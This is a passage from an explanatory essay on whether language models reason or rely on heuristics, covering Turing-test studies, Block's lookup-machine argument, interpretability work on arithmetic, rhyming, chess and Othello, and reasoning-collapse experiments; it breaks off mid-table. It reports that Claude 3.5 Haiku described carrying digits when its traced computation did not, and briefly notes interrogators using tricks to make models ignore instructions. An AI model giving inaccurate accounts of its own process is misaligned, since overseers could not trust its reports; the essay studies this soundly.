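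Jones and Bergen reject the objection that the models passed through superficial tricks, such as typing in slang. They argue that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass through tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. Their argument holds for programs like ELIZA, whose replies stop making sense under questioning, with or without slang. But once both witnesses can hold a sensible conversation, style may well decide between them. Passing therefore requires a good deal of conversational ability, but the success rate doesn't measure how much a model has beyond that point.

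Jones and Bergen chose the models' persona, an introverted teenager, after trying five prompts and seven models. They didn't ask the human witnesses to play it. In an interview for *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen said the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen don't think needing a persona prompt disqualifies the models, since developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Still, choosing which kind of person to imitate is part of playing the game well, and the researchers did it for the models.

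The results suggest that a machine can seem human for a few minutes without being intelligent. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that few researchers treat success in such tests as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is now too common to be a good sign of thought.

### Block's lookup machine

Block had argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not be enough. His target was the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, just is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument runs as follows:

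1. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which one side always responds sensibly. Because their number is finite, a large team of people could in principle write them all down.
3. A simple machine could store the list. Whenever the interrogator typed something, it would find a stored conversation that began with everything said so far and print the next sentence. It would then respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the interrogator typed.
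4. This machine would have no intelligence. It only searches a list, and the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Someone might object that programmers are responsible for any machine's intelligence. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. But if the lookup machine makes a good pun, a particular programmer thought of that pun and put it in the list. Block compares this with a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other, so his play is no evidence of his own ability.

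Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but whose minds work differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only processes as simple as searching a list. It therefore supports the sceptical claim in one respect, because it describes a perfect imitation without intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that every system that imitates people lacks it. (John Searle's better-known Chinese room argument concerns whether a program understands what it says, not what it is able to do.)

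### Why nobody could build it

The list would be impossibly long. Take a conversation of only 100 words, and suppose that each word could be any of 1,000. The number of possible conversations is

1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

A common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. If every atom stored one conversation, the universe could hold one in every 10²²⁰ possible conversations. Block considers a similar objection and roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation.

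Block suggests making the machine smaller by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so that only the interrogator's words multiply the branches. If the interrogator types half of the 100 words, this leaves 10¹⁵⁰ branches. He also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words, but that only reduces the number to about 3 × 10¹⁴⁶. The machine couldn't safely leave out replies to strange remarks, because interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games were most accurate when they typed something odd, such as random letters, or used standard tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. Block accepts that such savings only postpone the problem, since the number of branches still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

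Any physical system that reliably passes a long test, with questions the system's makers could not predict, must compute its replies rather than only look them up. This includes language models, because a network with a trillion parameters has nowhere near enough room for a table of possible conversations, however much of its training text it has memorised.

But computing replies is a low standard. ELIZA does it whenever a template turns a sentence that Weizenbaum never saw into a question. A system might get through a long conversation with thousands of such rules, with a correct method for each subject that comes up, or with some of both. Block suggests that a small tree combined with a collection of ELIZA's tricks might be enough to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions. Ruling out that a language model uses a complete table doesn't tell us which of these it does use,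 but evidence from inside the network can help settle that.

Block replies that his argument never depended on anyone being able to build the machine. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if something could satisfy it without being intelligent, even if that thing is physically impossible. A defender could change the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block answers that the defender would then be conceding his point, because the new definition refers to how the system works inside.

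His reply succeeds against people who define intelligence by behaviour, but it is weaker against those who treat behaviour only as evidence of intelligence. When they ask how an actual machine produced its answers, they can rule out the complete table, since no real system could contain it, but they still have to consider shallow rules. A tester can expose such rules by choosing questions they would get wrong.

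### Performance and competence

Choosing those questions well requires distinguishing competence from performance, as psychologists and linguists have long done. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because she knows the right form. Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because he never learned the language lacks competence.

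Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so similar performance does not necessarily show similar competence. For example, ELIZA and a psychiatrist might both ask about a patient's family. Failure does not necessarily show a lack of competence either, because something else may have prevented the system from using it.

Firestone's examples come from infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they look longer at objects that seem to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. Their poor control over their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but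 never its grammar. Removing the obstacle had not helped much, so it became more reasonable to conclude that the ability was missing.

The same procedure works for machines. GPT-4.5's failures to pass as human without a persona were failures of performance rather than ability, because the same network passed with different instructions. The Go program KataGo is closer to Nim, because it kept losing most games to the ring attack even with far more time to search.

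Defenders of AI systems who blame a failure on performance rather than a lack of ability need to name the obstacle, and such failures should become rarer once someone removes it. Sceptics who dismiss a success as surface imitation need to name a shortcut that could have produced it, and then find a task on which the shortcut and the ability would give different results.

### Simulating how a researcher thinks

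In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a task. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They then sorted each researcher's papers by topic, gave a language model the papers on earlier topics, and asked it to reason about a problem from the latest topic as the researcher would. Copying the researcher's old methods or favourite phrases should not help much on a new topic, but picking up their general way of approaching problems should.

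The main experiments used the 100 researchers whose papers people had annotated by hand. Three doctoral students rated the output of two models on one paper from each researcher. In some runs, the models saw papers on earlier topics, and in others they saw the researcher's other papers on the new topic:

| Model and papers supplied | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Simple imitation of past work | Tried to transfer the thinking but failed | Succeeded |
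|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, new topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-235B, new topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that current models can imitate an individual's behaviour but can't yet reliably take over the thinking behind it. When the models were given only a researcher's work on earlier topics, they often copied specific techniques from those papers. Training made this gap between behaviour and thinking clearer. Gu and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen-3-8B, on data from all the researchers together, with a profile to identify each one. Its output then shared more words with the real introductions, but its score for approaching problems from the researcher's usual starting point fell from 3.51 to 2.71 out of 5.

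These results are good evidence that a model can resemble a researcher on the surface without reasoning like them. They are weaker evidence about how well the models think. The three raters agreed only moderately. They also rated only models, so we don't know how often a colleague who had read the same papers would have succeeded. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, gave the scores out of 5, and these seem to reflect more than similarity to a particular researcher. GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 for the researcher's usual starting point without seeing any of that person's papers, and 4.26 after seeing the earlier ones. A much smaller model, LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored only 3.77 even when given the researcher's actual reasoning.

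The task also measures how closely a model matches one researcher, which is different from ability. A good scientist might be unable to predict how a rival would approach a problem. A model that found a better approach than the researcher's own could receive a low rating because its approach was different.

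## Heuristics and algorithms inside a trained network

Addition is a good task for testing whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm, because every sum has one right answer and researchers can compare the network's internal activity with several known correct procedures. Schoolchildren learn an algorithm that works for numbers of any length: they add digits column by column from the right and carry a one whenever a column reaches ten. A rule such as "the sum of two even numbers is even" only narrows down the answer, so it is a heuristic.

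### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count restarts from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with the correct answers, and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 31 comes after 30, and they didn't give the network a method for adding.

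The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a number a, it represents the sine and cosine of

w a, where w = 2πk/113

The frequency k is the number of full turns around the circle as a goes from 0 to 113. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, leaving out whole turns, 100 becomes an angle of 140.2° and 30 becomes 258.1°. These add up to 398.2°, which points in the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17.

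Because the network holds sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves, it combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, the angle-addition formulas give a cosine of (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79 and a sine of (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = 0.62, which correspond to an angle of 38.2°.

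The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This is exactly 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. One frequency would leave close rivals, so the network adds up the scores from all five. The table compares the right answer, 17, with two wrong ones, giving each frequency equal weight for simplicity:

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
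| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 is almost as good as 17 (its score is 0.998 before rounding), but the other frequencies rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else made them better. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward stage with values from simple trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy.

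The procedure is correct for all 12,769 sums when carried out exactly, so it is an algorithm for this task. The network carries it out approximately and gets nearly 100% of the unseen sums right. People supplied the answers used in training but did not supply or demonstrate the procedure. People already knew the trigonometry and could add modulo 113, so the network achieved nothing beyond human ability. But it shows that gradient descent can turn a list of correct answers into a correct general method.

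### From memorising to generalising

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered every training sum correctly but still failed on new ones, and its accuracy on new sums rose steeply only much later. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished method used, so they could trace what led up to the jump. At each stage of training, they removed those frequencies from the output and tested the network on the sums it had trained on. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network was memorising answers and did not use these frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, although it still did badly on new sums. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

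Part of the cause was weight decay, a common training rule that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero. The rotation method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never learned to handle new sums. With more training data, it learned to do so without the long delay.

For thousands of training passes, a test on new sums would have suggested that the network had only memorised answers, even though the general method was already forming inside it.

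Other small networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism, and that simpler networks without attention used many more frequencies. The paper argues that these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

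### Many partial rules

Researchers have found less tidy mechanisms in language models, which learn arithmetic from sums scattered through ordinary text, than in networks trained only to add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3). The models had to answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any working.

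The researchers used activation patching to find the parts responsible. They ran a model on two different problems, copied a piece of its internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In the later layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

Most of these units followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within a certain range. Several rules together can give the answer, though no single rule does. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results ending in 8, and a third of results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three.

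Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into such types. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on problems to which its rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. The researchers also found that the rules had built up gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they had replaced some other method.

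The researchers concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules rather than an algorithm or a memorised list of answers. When a model made a mistake, the relevant rules were usually present but gave the right answer too little support. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, so the digits do not arrive separately, which makes column addition difficult.

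### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same or closely related models and reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, a model would turn six tenths of the way round and then another nine tenths. This ends at five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, turns of 0.36 and 0.59 add up to 0.95, so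 the answer ends in 95. The line helps to tell 95 from 195, because the two numbers have the same positions on all four circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with the closest helix and measured how strongly this restored the right answer. The helix had 86% of the effect of the real representation, while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms had only 37%. They also identified parts of the network that bring together the helices for the two numbers being added, parts that build a helix for the sum, and parts that turn that helix into an answer. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, but they assume it uses trigonometric identities like those in the smaller network.

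The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. A unit that reads the ten-number circle will be most active when the sum ends in a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of the rotation. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular representations matter but think they are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama.

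The remaining disagreement is whether the model computes the whole sum as a rotation before it produces the answer, or only gathers partial information about the sum. Without the missing step, the evidence doesn't settle this. Either way, GPT-J got almost a fifth of the sums wrong, so its method is not a reliable implementation of an algorithm.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic, computed a single sum. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It is made of units called features, which often correspond to something recognisable, such as "the sum ends in 5". They then traced which features influenced which.

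When the model added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths. One worked with approximate sizes, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace of that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to calculate them because correct predictions required it. If so, the sceptical description fits the model's explanation, which copies what people say about carrying, but not its calculation, because people rarely write down anything like those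 two paths.

The model also used the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in texts that contained no written sum, where a memorised list of sums in the form "36+59=" would not have helped. In one text, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 is from 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

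Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Even in those cases, they see only a small part of what the model does.

### Can heuristics add up to an algorithm?

In the sum 36 + 59, neither path is enough by itself. The estimate of 92 is wrong, and a last digit of 5 fits 85, 95, 105 and many other numbers. But numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so 95 is the only one ending in 5 that is less than five away from 92. If the estimate is always that close to the true sum and the last digit is always right, choosing the number with that digit nearest the estimate is a correct algorithm for two-digit sums.

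One trace can't show that the estimate is always close enough. If the estimate were sometimes off by a little more than five, the model would give answers that had the right last digit but were off by exactly ten. A tester could look for such errors by checking only the model's answers.

Being correct on every two-digit sum is also an easy test, because a table of all 10,000 answers would pass it. Longer numbers are a more informative test. Column addition handles numbers of any length with only a hundred facts about pairs of digits and a rule for carrying. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, so a collection of such rules has to keep growing as the numbers get longer. Enough heuristics can therefore make an algorithm for a limited range of inputs, but not for addition in general unless something in the system applies the same few rules repeatedly.

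A transformer can carry out this kind of repetition by writing down its working, because it can reread its own output. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* that language models in ordinary use mostly associate patterns and lack a working memory for running algorithms. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to write out long multiplication. It first practised the separate steps, such as multiplying two digits and adding the carry, and then learned to write a full solution. For 5847 × 2, it would write 7 × 2 = 14, put down the 4, carry the 1, and continue to 11694. They report that this training makes the model considerably better at carrying out the algorithm and at generalising.

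In this case people did supply the procedure, and the model learned it by copying examples. This is imitation, but the model is using a correct method rather than a rule of thumb, because it copies every step.

### Looking ahead in chess

A rule of thumb usually depends only on the current situation, so choosing a chess move for what it will make possible later seems to require more than a rule of thumb. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does, normally combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network then chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it.

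Jenner and colleagues chose tactical chess puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. Disturbing the network's internal activity for the squares of those later moves did unusually heavy damage to its choices. Suppose a sacrifice works only because a rook can deliver checkmate on a certain square on the next turn. If the network picked the sacrifice merely because the position looked familiar, disturbing its activity for the mating square shouldn't matter much. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple program trained to read the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

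Jenner and colleagues don't know what algorithm the network uses, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found that look-ahead varied strongly between positions, so it probably works alongside simpler rules.

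*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation and then plays a different one. It concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues used a rhyming couplet to test whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, prepares for later ones. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the second as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when the model had chosen "rabbit".

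Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, including "like".

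Lindsey and colleagues inserted planned words into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. Human poets also choose rhymes in advance, and the model may have learned to do so because it helps to predict their poems. Even so, planning a rhyme goes beyond copying the text of those poems, which contains the finished lines but not the moment when each poet chose the rhyme.

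### Changing the wording of a problem

Examining the inside of a network takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. Another approach is to change a problem in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the answers get worse. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 school math word problems from a popular test into templates, so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the steps of the solution.

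Changing the numbers in the problems lowered the average scores, though only slightly for the best models. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 percentage points and that of other models by up to about 65.

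Someone who works out what the problem describes has no reason to subtract the small kiwis. A system might make this mistake if it relies on a rule such as "use every number in the question", which usually works because school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers. Such a rule would be a heuristic in the sceptic's sense. But pupils who have learned what to expect from school problems might make the same mistake, and the study didn't include any pupils.

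### The Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of accuracy

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the size of a problem instead. Some of the same Apple researchers took part. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that a computer can check move by move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short algorithm solves it for any number of discs n:

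1. Move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg by the same method.
2. Move the largest disc to its destination.
3. Move the n − 1 discs on top of it, again by the same method.

This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. Claude was almost perfect with five discs. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy fell and then collapsed to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their length limits. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included the algorithm.

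Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, made three objections:

- The models have limited space for their output. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 discs would not fit into the 64,000 tokens that Claude was allowed. Models sometimes broke off earlier and wrote that the pattern continues.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the researchers counted every answer as a failure.
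- When asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of a list of moves, several models usually succeeded.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, but it doesn't explain why Claude also failed with three pairs. That version can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of this puzzle. The space limit doesn't fully explain the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi either. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before the puzzle reached nine discs, well short of the limit, and suggests that they stopped too early because they misjudged how much room they had.

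The test with programs was small, and the program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised it. Still, the result fits the finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. Both suggest that the models had trouble with this puzzle mainly because they struggled to carry out a long procedure, rather than to find one.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones tested in *GSM-Symbolic* from 2024 or earlier. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so we can't infer where they fail from the problem sizes and wordings at which the older models failed.

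### Telling a heuristic from a slip

A system can follow a correct algorithm and still give wrong answers if it occasionally slips. Suppose it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes T moves without error with probability

P = p^T

Lawsen uses this formula to show how quickly small errors build up. It also makes a prediction that can be compared with the puzzle results. If a model solves the five-disc puzzle 98% of the time, it must make each move correctly about 99.93% of the time. At that rate, its success on larger puzzles would be:

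| Discs | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% |
| 8 | 255 | 85% |
| 9 | 511 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 7% |

The collapse was much steeper than this, since most models were close to zero before nine discs. If the rate of slips were constant, the first error would also tend to come at about the same move in any long enough puzzle, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve. Occasional random slips alone can't explain these results. Either the models became less careful as the task grew, or they stopped following the procedure and guessed or abbreviated the rest.

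More generally, the two explanations predict different patterns of errors:

| | Heuristic | Algorithm with occasional slips |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors occur | On particular kinds of input, even short ones | Anywhere, and more often in longer tasks |
| When the system tries again | Often the same mistake | Usually a mistake in a different place |
| Irrelevant changes of wording | Can change the answer | Make little difference |
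| Unfamiliar numbers or puzzles | Much worse results | Similar results for the same number of steps |
| Checking each step | Helps little, because the rule itself is wrong | Helps a lot |

Checking is probably the most useful of these tests. A system that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 would complete the ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time. If it worked out every move three times independently and took the majority answer, it would succeed about 99.7% of the time. This wouldn't help a system that relied on a wrong rule, because it would make the same mistake all three times.

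By these standards, the kiwi errors and Claude's failure after four moves of River Crossing look like the results of heuristics. Ben Slama and Armetta cite a similar finding that language models did arithmetic better with numbers that appeared more often in their training text. An algorithm such as column addition is no harder to use with rare numbers than with common ones of the same length. The Tower of Hanoi results are mixed, because the models could state the procedure but did not follow it consistently.

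People make both kinds of mistake too. Someone who adds two 500-digit numbers by hand and gets each column right 99.9% of the time will finish without an error only about 61% of the time. A dropped carry wouldn't show that this person cannot add. But some children always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 52 − 17 becomes 45. They make this mistake even in short problems, and repeating the work doesn't help, because they are following the wrong rule.

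## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

One well-chosen problem is enough to expose a wrong rule for subtraction. A wrong rule can stay hidden much longer in a system that predicts events in the world. The system may predict correctly in every case anyone has checked without representing any of the process that produces the events.

In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues described two views of learning. One is pattern recognition, which means finding features that predict well in a particular task. The other is model building, which means building a model of what causes the observations, then using it to explain them, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. Lake and colleagues saw human thought as mainly model building and thought the neural networks of the time usually aimed at pattern recognition.

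Researchers now ask whether a network trained only to predict can learn a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system the data describe. The state is whatever determines what can happen next, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game.

### Kepler and Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found a rule connecting the length of a planet's year, T, with its average distance from the Sun, a. In Earth years and multiples of the Earth's distance, the rule is

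T² = a³

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 11.9 Earth years, and it does. Isaac Newton later explained such patterns by a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's rule follows from this law, but with an extra term for the mass of the star, M, measured in Suns:

T² = a³ / M

For the Sun's own planets M is 1, and the two formulas agree. Around a star four times as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance would complete an orbit in half a year, while Kepler's formula would still give a full year. Newton's law also covers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't address, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet or where a spacecraft will go after firing its engine. (Einstein's theory corrects Newton's in turn, so an "underlying law" here is one that holds across many more situations, not a perfect description.)

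### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The position on the board can be worked out from the list of earlier moves, but the list does not show it directly.

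In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. They represented each square by an arbitrary symbol and gave the network neither a board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began on one of the four possible opening squares still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

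Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training a probe, a small second network that uses the first one's internal activity to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes of a network with random parameters misclassified at least 25%.

A probe might be able to read the board from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use that information to choose moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity until the probe read one square differently, then let the network finish its computation. Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because doing so traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move traps nothing in that row, and the network should stop predicting it unless it traps discs in another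 direction.

The predictions followed the edits. They differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially informative because the network could not have seen those positions in training.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network's code for the board is simpler than it had seemed. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, a probe that only computes weighted sums of the network's activity classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. But from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicted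 legal moves correctly before the probe could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

According to a later interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the network seems to work out the board by combining many rules that each cover a small area. Under one such rule, if a player has moved to A4 and the next two squares along are occupied, the network shifts its estimate for those squares and the one after them towards "opponent's". This is wrong whenever one of the two squares holds the player's own disc, and later layers have to correct it. For about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal in Othello, the researchers found an individual unit that detects the pattern almost perfectly. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains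 a single compact algorithm, but they doubted it.

One reader objected in the comments that an algorithm would look much the same if its steps ran in parallel. A circuit that adds two numbers also consists of simple local operations. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate them all, as one sentence about trapping discs generates all 1,036 patterns. The evidence that the network represents the board is therefore stronger than the evidence that it holds a compact version of the rules. Still, the board was never in its data, so by building a representation of it, the network did more than reproduce surface patterns in move lists.

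### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The researchers took the starting points and destinations from real taxi rides but computed the routes. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random wanderings.

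Nearly 100% of the turns these networks predicted were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' activity in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal next steps are weak evidence that it has learned a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, the columns are rarely full. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the board, would therefore make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

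They therefore tested whether the networks recognised the same place after different routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward directions should be acceptable after both. They also tested what happened when a detour replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones:

| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid routes without detours | Valid with 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced | With 75% replaced |
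|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
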